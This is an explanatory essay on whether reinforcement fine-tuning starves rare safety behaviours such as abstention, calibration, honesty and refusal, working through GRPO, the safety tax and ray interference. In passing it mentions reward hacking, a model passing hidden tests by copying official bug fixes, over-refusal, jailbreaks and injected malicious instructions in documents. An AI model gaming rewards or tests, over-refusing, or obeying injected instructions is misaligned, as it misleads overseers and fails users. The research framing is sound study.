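# Does reinforcement fine-tuning starve safety behaviours that are rarely rewarded early in training?

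## How reinforcement fine-tuning works and which safety behaviours are in question

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training large language models. By then, a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make better-scored answers more likely. Developers use the method to improve a model's mathematics, programming, tool use and conversation. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study of a model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes it as a standard stage of training.

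In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, so a behaviour it almost never produces can almost never earn a reward. Safety behaviours such as admitting ignorance, reporting uncertainty and declining the right requests may be rarer at the start of training than competent attempts at mathematics problems. Training might then improve the model's mathematics while these behaviours stagnate or decay. Whether this happens depends on the details of the training step.

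### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 32 questions per step and sampled 16 answers to each, 512 in all. The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training is on-policy when the answers are sampled from the current policy.

The next step is to score the model's response. For a mathematics problem, a simple rule can return 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Such a score is a verifiable reward. DeepSeek added a second rule that checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the designated tags.

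The optimiser then needs to know which way to move the parameters. The policy-gradient formula supplies the direction:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the expected reward, x a prompt and y an answer sampled from the policy. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely. A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how much better y scored than the model's typical answer to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an answer with zero advantage contributes nothing to the gradient.

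The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula with a short piece of calculus. The expected reward on a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y | x) times the reward R(x, y). Differentiating that sum, and using the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π, gives the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), an average that sampling can estimate. Subtracting from R any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the noise, which is why advantages are used instead of raw rewards. This average matters for rare behaviours because it weights each answer by its probability, π(y | x). An answer with a probability of one in ten thousand gets a weight of one in ten thousand, and it will usually not appear in a batch of 512.

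Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later models, compares the G answers to one prompt with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a model samples four answers to a factual question. One is right, two are wrong, and the fourth is "I don't know". If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation get +1.5 and −0.5.) The update therefore pushes "I don't know" down as much as each wrong answer.

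GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it and clips the update so that one batch cannot move the policy too far. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

Many versions of the objective also contain a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is a frozen reference model, typically the one from which training started. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The optimiser then maximises

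E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with β setting the strength of the pull. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so that the anchor itself moved. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many projects that train reasoning on verifiable rewards have dropped the penalty altogether. For safety behaviours the penalty works as indirect protection. It pulls the whole distribution back toward the reference, including whatever abstentions and refusals the reference produced, though only on the prompts that are in the training set.

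### Imitation, preferences and verifiable rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Its update also follows ∇ log π(y | x), but y comes from a human writer or another model, so the method can teach an answer that the model would never have sampled. Reinforcement fine-tuning learns only from answers the model samples itself, so its effect on a behaviour depends heavily on the initial rate. This is how often, before reinforcement begins, the model shows the behaviour on prompts that call for it.

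Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this directly by rewarding models only for producing one particular film quotation in full. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for some 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. When the researchers first raised the starting probability with supervised fine-tuning, learning was quick. A single quotation is a very artificial target, and the two Qwen models differ in more than their starting rates, so the two percentages don't establish a general threshold. The all-or-nothing reward also matters. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently fine-grained and accurate reward, with credit for partial progress, can teach a behaviour that starts with a probability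 close to zero.

Training on human preferences is used for prompts that have no reference solution. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to score new answers. Often a model makes the comparisons instead of people. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The model being trained can exploit errors in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

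Training on verifiable rewards replaces the preference model with signals that can be checked automatically, such as unit tests for a program or an exact match for a number (Tu, Wu and colleagues, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025). Rubrics fall somewhere between the two. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a language model checks each answer against a list of small criteria, and the reward is the fraction of them that the answer meets.

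### Many tasks and many rewards

A developer with several goals can use different reward functions for different prompts. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as K tasks, each with its own prompts and reward function. The standard objective is the unweighted average of the K expected rewards, minus any KL penalty. This average can rise while the expected reward on one task stays the same, and the gradients from all the tasks update the same parameters.

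The other option is to attach several rewards to a single answer. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice is to add the rewards up and run GRPO on the total. If one reward is for being correct and another is for expressing suitable doubt, a correct but overconfident answer scores 1 + 0 and a wrong but properly hedged one scores 0 + 1, so the two get identical advantages within a group. Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights.

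A mathematics problem and a harmful request compete for space in the batch and for the same parameters, whereas accuracy and calibration on one question compete within a single reward. DeepSeek-R1's training combined both arrangements. Its mathematics answers earned equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format, while safety and helpfulness had separate prompts and reward models.

Current models train on far more goals than that. NVIDIA used to run separate reinforcement stages for separate tasks, but trained the family described in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) on all of them at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model from that family that trained on 21 environments (collections of tasks, each with its own scoring) and 37 datasets, which covered mathematics, code, science, safety, chat and long documents, among other things. Each step used 256 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt.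 Its developers report that training on the mixture gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions elsewhere. This is some evidence that tasks in a mixture don't only harm each other. By October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) had described a stage that combines verifiable and preference rewards in one run and sends each answer to the verifier or reward model for its environment.

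Some developers do not train on all tasks together. The Ministral models trained first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and then on general prompts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and replaces the mixed reinforcement stage. DeepSeek trains specialist models separately with GRPO, then combines them through on-policy distillation, in which one student model writes answers and learns to match a specialist's probabilities for each token. NVIDIA adds such a stage after its joint training. Distillation gives a signal on every token, so it does not depend on the model producing a rare rewarded answer, but it does not make all skills improve at the same pace. When training Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA saw some benchmarks peak within a few steps and then decline while others were still climbing, so it split the distillation into two stages.

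### The behaviours in question

**Abstention** means saying "I don't know" or saying that a question has no answer. Some papers call it refusal. A reward for correctness alone gives abstention zero, while a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so abstaining can never score better than guessing. A reward that checks for abstention has to score it differently from a wrong answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the reward used in one such method, TruthRL: +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a separate value r for a valid abstention. A guess then scores 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is the better choice whenever p is below (1 + r)/2, which is one half when r = 0.

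That rule changes the rewards in the worked group of four to 1, −1, −1 and 0. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the advantage of "I don't know" rises from −0.58 to +0.30, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.90. This gain occurs only because one of the four samples happened to be an abstention. The value of r is also hard to set. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a flat reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made a search agent abstain 99.9% of the time. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's developers repeatedly adjusted the abstention reward during training to balance accuracy against false answers.

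**Reported confidence** is the model's statement of how likely it is to be right, such as "80% sure". It is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that four in five of the answers given at 80% are correct. A correctness reward gives "certainly Canberra" and "possibly Canberra" the same score, so it does not directly train calibration. The same correctness check can be used to reward calibration, however. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let c be the stated confidence, and set the reward to −(c − z)². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports c = p. This reward must be combined with a reward for correctness on the same answer, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence.

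**Honesty about one's own conduct** concerns what a model tells people about its work: whether it ran the tests, read the sources it cites, or took a shortcut. A reward could compare the model's account with a log of its actions where one exists, but for some claims, such as why it chose one approach over another, there may be no log to check. A correctness reward depends only on the finished work. In the software-engineering training for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a verifier ran hidden tests on the model's code and returned a pass or a fail. The model could have passed by copying the official fix for each bug, so the developers deleted the later history from the code repository and blocked the commands that could have downloaded it. These measures remove one way of cheating, but they don't make the reward depend on whether the model describes its work truthfully.

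**Refusal** means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, and over-refusal means declining a harmless one. A correctness reward does not train refusal, because mathematics problems never call for it and harmful requests have no reference solution. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. A model could satisfy such a reward by refusing everything, so a second reward is needed to discourage refusals of harmless prompts. *Nemotron 3 Super* includes one environment to reduce over-refusal and another to build resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing.

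As Tu and colleagues point out, no program can fully check whether a refusal was appropriate, so developers often use other language models as judges, whose verdicts can shift with small changes in the set-up. Narrower cases allow an exact check. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes tasks in which a document contains a hidden malicious instruction, and the verifier only checks whether the model made the specific tool call the attacker wanted.

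These behaviours may occur at different rates when reinforcement begins. NVIDIA's supervised data for Nemotron 3 Super included examples of refusing with a brief explanation, offering helpline information, and answering only the benign part of a request, so the model was trained to refuse before reinforcement began. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to express doubt. A method called R-Tuning records which training questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to add "I am unsure" to its answers on those questions and "I am sure" on the rest.

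## What starvation means, and three other reasons a behaviour can fade

The worry that strong skills grow at the expense of rare safety behaviours rests on four premises:

1. Some safety behaviours start with a low initial rate.
2. On-policy training is slow where success is rare.
3. Updates for strong skills push the rare behaviour down, or outweigh the updates that would raise it.
4. The gap does not close within a normal training run.

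The initial rate has to be measured separately for each behaviour and each model, just before reinforcement begins. Refusal rates, for example, can differ widely between models. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five reasoning models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The smallest DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 88% of them, and Qwen3-8B to 36%. The premise of a low initial rate can therefore hold for the DeepSeek model, where safe responses were rare, but not for Qwen3-8B, where they were common.

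Learning from rare successes is slow because the policy gradient weights each answer by its probability. Suppose one parameter sets the probability p of a behaviour through the logistic function, and the behaviour earns 1 while everything else earns 0. The gradient of the expected reward is then p(1 − p), and a small gradient step changes p in proportion to p²(1 − p)². This change is about 640 times larger at p = 50% than at p = 1%. GRPO weakens the effect because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards enlarges the updates from rare successes. Partial credit also weakens it, so the starvation premise requires a reward that is close to all-or-nothing.

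Slow learning by itself only delays a behaviour. Strong skills can hold it back only if they depend on the same parameters and their updates either oppose the behaviour or use up most of the total step size the optimiser allows. Combined with on-policy sampling, this interference can produce ray interference, in which a learner masters one component at a time, with long plateaus in between.

For the last premise to hold, the gap must also last until training ends, either because the plateau is longer than the training run or because the behaviour declines faster than its occasional rewards can raise it. The 40-step plateau that Clay and colleagues saw in Qwen2-7B would hardly matter in a run of 1,700 steps.

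A behaviour is starved when it earns a reward whenever it appears but still fails to improve, because too few samples contain it or other updates outweigh its own. Missing rewards, forgetting and trade-offs can also produce a flat or falling curve, so the curve alone is not enough to diagnose starvation.

### Missing rewards, forgetting and trade-offs

A reward is missing when the score does not depend on the behaviour, or when it penalises it. If only correct answers are rewarded, a model learns to guess instead of abstaining, however often it abstained at the start. Some researchers call this loss of abstention the hallucination tax. Tu and colleagues counted factual questions to which a model gave no extractable answer, and found 480 for DeepSeek-V3 and 81 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 abstained often enough for training to learn from it, so starvation is a poor explanation for the drop.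 Reinforcement may not fully explain it either. Among 32B Qwen models, the count fell from 2,492 to 76 after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and a model trained with reinforcement had a similar count of 63.

Forgetting occurs when a model already shows a behaviour often, but training on other prompts changes shared parameters and the behaviour declines as a side effect. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Qwen model with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful requests, and s1.1-32B did so for 60.4%. The reasoning training was supervised, and there is evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

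In a trade-off, the model cannot fully meet two goals at once. A model that cannot always tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones will lose some correct answers if it abstains more. The conflict would ease if the model got better at telling them apart, but not if abstention earned more reward.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a developer changes the training:

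| Explanation | Increase or add a reward | Add prompts that call for the behaviour | Train longer | Raise the initial rate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | Little change while samples are rare | Faster progress | A late rise, unless other updates keep winning | Quick and lasting gains |
| Missing reward | Gains, once the behaviour earns something | No gain, or a faster decline if the reward penalises it | No recovery | Gains that fade |
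| Forgetting | Recovery, if the training set has suitable prompts | Quick recovery, if they carry a reward | Further loss | Later loss |
| Trade-off | Gains, at a cost to the other goal | Gains, at a cost to the other goal | Both goals level off | The same final balance, reached sooner |

Increasing a reward can be a weak test. If abstention is the only answer that gets a nonzero reward on a prompt, multiplying that reward by ten doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also grows tenfold. The developer would have to give those prompts more weight in the update instead.

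*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests some easier checks. It attributes the loss of a capability to an alignment tax if careful prompting or a few worked examples restore it, and to forgetting if the model has become much worse at predicting text like its pretraining data. These checks can show whether an ability is still there, but they do not distinguish starvation from a trade-off, because a starved behaviour might also return with the right prompt.

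### A model that abstains on 1% of unanswerable questions

A hypothetical model abstains on 1% of unanswerable questions when reinforcement begins. At each step, the model gives 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Four of the questions are unanswerable, and the other 28 are mathematics problems. On the unanswerable questions, an abstention earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. After 1,000 steps, the model is much better at mathematics but still abstains on 1% of unanswerable questions.

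Each step contains 64 answers to unanswerable questions, of which an average of 0.64 are abstentions. Just under half of the steps contain at least one abstention. The whole run contains about 640 rewarded abstentions, which should have raised the abstention rate unless something counteracted them. Rarity alone is therefore a weak explanation here, and the main suspected cause is the updates for mathematics.

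The same average could also arise if the model always abstained on one unanswerable question in a hundred and never on the rest, rather than having a 1% chance of abstaining on each. All 16 answers to any one question would then get the same reward, so the 640 abstentions would provide no training signal under GRPO.

The most informative experiment is to raise the initial rate. The developer fine-tunes the model on a few hundred example abstentions until it abstains on 30% of unanswerable questions, then repeats the reinforcement run. If the rate climbs to 90% and the model still answers the questions it can answer, that would be strong evidence of starvation. If the rate climbs but the model also abstains on a fifth of the answerable questions, there is a trade-off.

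If the rate falls back to 1%, the next step is to train on the unanswerable questions alone. If abstention then rises, that would mean the mathematics updates had been pushing it down. If it falls, that would suggest the reward is faulty, for example because the checker fails to recognise the model's wording.

If the reward counts only correct answers, every answer to an unanswerable question scores 0, so the model learns nothing from those questions. On mathematics problems, training makes abstentions less likely, along with wrong answers, and the model may then abstain less on unanswerable questions too. A reward for abstention might help, but more prompts or training steps would not.

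The model could have forgotten the behaviour during supervised training, before reinforcement began. If a checkpoint from before the supervised stage abstained on 60% of unanswerable questions, that stage caused the low initial rate, and starvation explains only why reinforcement failed to restore it. The drop from 2,492 to 76 in the Qwen comparison and the rise in harmful answers after s1.1-32B's reasoning training both fit this order of events.

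### The Pareto front and weighted sums

Whether two goals conflict depends on what scores other parameter settings could achieve. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions. One parameter setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of scores that Pareto optimal settings achieve. A model on the front can improve on one goal only by getting worse on another. If a model is not on the front, it could improve on at least one goal without getting worse on the others, so a trade-off cannot explain why it fails to improve.

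*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured several versions of a 7B reasoning model on harmful and harmless requests. The original had a safety score of 51.7% and refused 4.7% of the harmless requests. A version trained on SafeChain, a public set of safe answers with long reasoning, did better on both, at 59.3% and 2.0%, so the original was not on the front. The paper's own method reached 96.1% safety but refused 22.3% of the harmless requests. When the researchers left harmless prompts out of the training, those figures rose to 99.0% and 47.7%. Among the three trained versions, the safer ones refused more harmless requests, so together they trace a rough front.

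Developers often combine several goals by maximising a weighted sum, which can miss parts of the front. Suppose only three policies are possible, with scores out of 100:

| Policy | Correct answers | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 90 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal. With weight w on correct answers and 1 − w on abstention, A totals 10 + 80w, C totals 90 − 80w, and B always totals 45. The better of A and C always totals at least 50, so no choice of weights selects B. A weighted sum can select only points where a straight line touches the front from outside, and B lies in a dent that no such line reaches.

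Tossing a coin between A and C for each prompt would average 50 on both goals and beat B. So if a policy could take any distribution over answers, the front would have no dents. Dents come from the limits of what a particular network can represent. Weights can be hard to tune even without dents. In this example, the best pure policy jumps from C to A as w passes one half. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) instead maximises one goal while holding the others above chosen thresholds. A threshold of 40 for abstention would select B.

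Chen and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can also go wrong within a single step. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a gradient of (10, 0) for mathematics and (−1, 1) for abstention. A small step along their sum, (9, 1), changes the mathematics score in proportion to 10 × 9 = 90 and the abstention score in proportion to −9 + 1 = −8. A step along (1, 2) would have raised both, in proportion to 10 and 1. Someone who saw only the scores might call the fall in abstention a trade-off, even though both scores could still have risen together. The fall counts as starvation if abstention was earning rewards throughout.

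### The alignment tax in 2021 and 2022

Much of the evidence for a conflict between safety and other goals concerns the alignment tax, the capability a model loses when developers train it for safety or human preferences. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. They used a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models significantly worse, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, it lowered performance slightly, and the drop did not depend much on the model's size.

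The tax was larger when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They maximised a preference reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an earlier algorithm than GRPO, and the model got worse at several public tests of reading and translation. To repair this, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement stage and maximised

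E[ r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) ] + γ · E_pretrain[ log π(x) ]

The first expectation is the reward minus a KL penalty, with the supervised model π_SFT as the reference. The second makes passages from GPT-3's pretraining data more likely. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer sampled in reinforcement. The scores below are for the models with 175 billion parameters, with worked examples in the prompt:

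| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about passages (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with reference answers. Mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and most of it on the other two tests, and people liked the model's answers about as much as before. Chen and colleagues cite InstructGPT's alignment tax as a sign of conflicting objectives. Forgetting fits these results better, because if the objectives truly conflicted, people would have liked the answers less as the lost skills returned. There may also be a small conflict, since raising γ, the weight on the pretraining text, lowered the reward somewhat.

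A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, in a 1.3B model, the losses remained and the reward dropped significantly. The persistence of the losses is consistent with the penalty applying only to the training prompts.

Sometimes most of the drop in a score came from supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement began. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and a version with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8. Adding PPO brought the score to 13.1, or 15.2 when pretraining text was mixed into the training.

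*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) reports that supervised training to abstain barely reduced a model's general helpfulness, which GPT-4 rated at an average of 8.62 out of 10 before the training and 8.61 after. However, the requests included summaries and creative writing. A test of factual questions would have been more likely to reveal needless abstentions.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Huang and colleagues found a much larger cost in reasoning models. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each request with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and the other was a sample from SafeChain. Reasoning accuracy is the average over three tests of mathematics and science:

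| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their experiment cannot distinguish a trade-off from forgetting, because the safety stage was supervised and included no mathematics to maintain the earlier skill. One of their results doesn't look like a trade-off, because the model got worse on both measures. When they trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its score on a science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4% and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to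 30.5%.

Surveys disagree about how general the trade-off between safety and usefulness is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a gain in one must reduce the other.

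More recent experiments support the second view. Fu and colleagues asked whether part of the tax comes from the training method. In their on-policy method, a model wrote its own answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and training moved its probabilities for each token toward those of a frozen copy that had been given an added instruction. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on answers that the same model had written in advance. Across five models, the on-policy method scored 3.0 points higher on reasoning and 4.0 points higher on a combined safety score.

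Qwen3-8B's reasoning score rose from 84.0 before training to 86.6 after, while its harmful answers fell from 27.3% to 1.9%. The reasoning gain came entirely from two programming tests, and its mathematics and science scores fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score still dropped, from 51.7 to 48.0. The two methods also differ in their loss functions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, but it does show that much of the decline in reasoning depends on how developers train the model.

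Sun and colleagues measured the tax under reinforcement fine-tuning itself. They define it as

T = max(0, J_r(θ₀) − J_r(θ))

where J_r is the expected score on reasoning prompts, θ₀ the parameters before safety training and θ the parameters after it. GRPO with a single safety reward lowered the average over five capability tests from 65.5 to 61.8 in a 7B model and from 73.4 to 72.5 in a 14B model. These losses are far smaller than the 31 points that DirectRefusal cost s1.1-32B, although the models and tests differ.

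Sun and colleagues' own method adds reasoning prompts to the training and removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. It brought the averages to 64.8 and 73.8, which they describe as effectively eliminating the tax. The 14B model's gain over its starting point is smaller than the effect of one extra correct answer on AIME24, a mathematics test with 30 problems. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Most of that drop occurred during a supervised warm-up on just 100 examples, which left the score at 34.9.

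Sun and colleagues also ran their method on the 7B model without the reasoning prompts. The programming score fell further, to 30.1, and a score for recognising risks in the model's reasoning fell from 78.0 to 61.9. If reasoning and safety had been competing for the same capacity, removing the reasoning prompts should have improved safety.

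## Ray interference: an exact model of two skills that share parameters

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) gave an exact mathematical model of how a strong skill can hold back a weak one. They solved a learning problem with three parameters, one of which affects two skills in opposite ways. They chose the name because a plot of the learner's paths looked to them like a ray fish.

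### Two contexts, two actions and a shared bias

The problem is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, picks an action, receives a reward and starts again. The reward is 1 for action 1 in context 1 or action 2 in context 2, and 0 otherwise. Context 1 could stand for an answerable question and context 2 for an unanswerable one, with action 1 as answering and action 2 as abstaining.

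Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing the right action in each context. With σ as the logistic function, they are

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)

J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ each affect one context, while θ₃ is a bias toward action 1 in both. In the question example, θ₃ is a general tendency to answer, which helps with answerable questions and hurts with unanswerable ones. The learner can master both skills by making θ₁ and θ₂ large, so any conflict between them occurs before the end of training.

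The gradients of the two skills are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) · (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) · (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the two skills' gradients. If the cosine is positive, a small step along one skill's gradient also improves the other skill, and if it is negative, the step makes the other skill worse. In this model the factors J(1 − J) cancel, so the cosine is −1/2 for all parameter values.

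Training follows the sum of the two gradients. With exact gradients and very small steps, each skill changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient with that sum:

dJ₁/dt = 2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

dJ₂/dt = 2[J₂(1 − J₂)]² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The positive term is the progress a skill makes from its own rewards. The negative term is the interference, which is the same for both skills. When J₂ is small, its own progress shrinks with the square of J₂, but the interference shrinks only in proportion to J₂, so the interference is larger if J₂ is small enough.

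### How the weak skill falls before it rises

Suppose the learner is right half the time in context 1 and 2% of the time in context 2. Then J₁(1 − J₁) is 0.25 and J₂(1 − J₂) is 0.0196, which gives

dJ₁/dt = 2 × 0.25² − 0.25 × 0.0196 ≈ 0.120

dJ₂/dt = 2 × 0.0196² − 0.25 × 0.0196 ≈ −0.004

The strong skill improves quickly and the weak one gets worse, even though the learner earns a full reward every time it gets context 2 right. J₂ falls whenever J₂(1 − J₂) is less than half of J₁(1 − J₁). When J₁ is 0.5, for example, J₂ falls if it is below about 0.15. Schaul and colleagues call a region where only one skill improves "winner-take-all". If a learner starts with both skills near zero, at a uniformly random angle from the origin on a plot of J₂ against J₁, it has about a 59% chance of starting in such a region.

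The pressure on the weak skill eases as the strong one nears perfection, because J₁(1 − J₁) goes to zero. If J₂ were still 0.02 when J₁ reached 0.98, it would rise, but at a rate of only 0.0004. By then, however, J₂ has dropped much lower. Solving the equations numerically from the same starting point gives this path:

| Time | Strong skill, J₁ | Weak skill, J₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 98% | 0.4% |
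| 100 | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| 190 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 350 | 99.6% | 2% |
| 380 | 98% | 50% |

The weak skill takes about 350 units of time to get back to where it started, and then only about 30 more to reach 50%. If the learner had trained on context 2 alone, J₂ would have gone from 2% to 50% in about 28 units.

The long wait occurs near a saddle point. Both rates are zero at the four corners, where each skill is at either 0 or 1. Every path that starts between the corners eventually leads to (1, 1), where both skills are mastered, and paths lead away from (0, 0). The other two corners are saddle points, which a path can approach from one direction and leave in another. Near a saddle point, both rates shrink with the square of the distance to it, so a path that passes very close takes a very long time to leave.

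Schaul and colleagues define a plateau as a point where growth in the total, J₁ + J₂, stops slowing down and begins to speed up again. In the bandit, plateaus lie on the line J₁ + J₂ = 1, where the total grows at a rate of 2[J₁(1 − J₁)]². They call this rate ε, and a smaller ε means a flatter plateau. The path in the table crosses the line at about time 190, with ε near 0.00003. The total was growing more than 4,000 times faster at the start.

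### Why supervised learning avoids the plateau

Schaul and colleagues then trained the same three parameters by supervised learning, showing the learner the right action in each context. Supervised learning follows the gradient of log J, which is the gradient of J multiplied by 1/J, so the factor in front of each gradient changes from J(1 − J) to 1 − J.

The extra J in reinforcement learning comes from on-policy sampling. The learner can earn a reward for the right action only when it chooses that action, which happens with probability J. In supervised learning, it sees the right action every time, and the signal is strongest where the learner is worst. The weak skill now changes at the rate

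dJ₂/dt = J₂(1 − J₂)(1 − 2J₂ + J₁)

From the same starting point, J₂ immediately rises at a rate of about 0.029, while J₁ rises at only 0.005. The cosine is still −1/2, but the interference now mainly slows the skill that is already good. Schaul and colleagues proved that the supervised learning curve, measured as log J₁ + log J₂, has no plateaus.

Replacing some of the learner's own choices with random ones has a similar effect. If 10% of the actions are random, the learner will sometimes try the right action even when J is zero, so its signal no longer vanishes. In the worked example, J₂ would still decline at first, but at roughly half the rate. With entirely random actions, J₂ would rise from the start.

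### Simulations with more skills and fewer ingredients

To see how often plateaus occur, Schaul and colleagues ran many simulations in which J₁ and J₂ initially summed to 0.2. With sampled actions, 20% of the runs crossed a very flat plateau, with ε at or below 0.00001. With exact gradients, about half of the paths from this total hit a plateau flat enough to make learning around ten times slower. Runs mostly avoided slow plateaus when J₁ and J₂ started roughly equal, and were more likely to hit one the more unequal the two skills were at the start.

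The very flat plateaus depended on both interference between the skills and the link between how good a skill is and how fast it improves. They disappeared when each skill had its own parameters, which removes the interference, and when the learner trained on random actions or by supervised learning, which breaks the link. Replacing the three parameters with deeper or wider neural networks did not change the overall behaviour.

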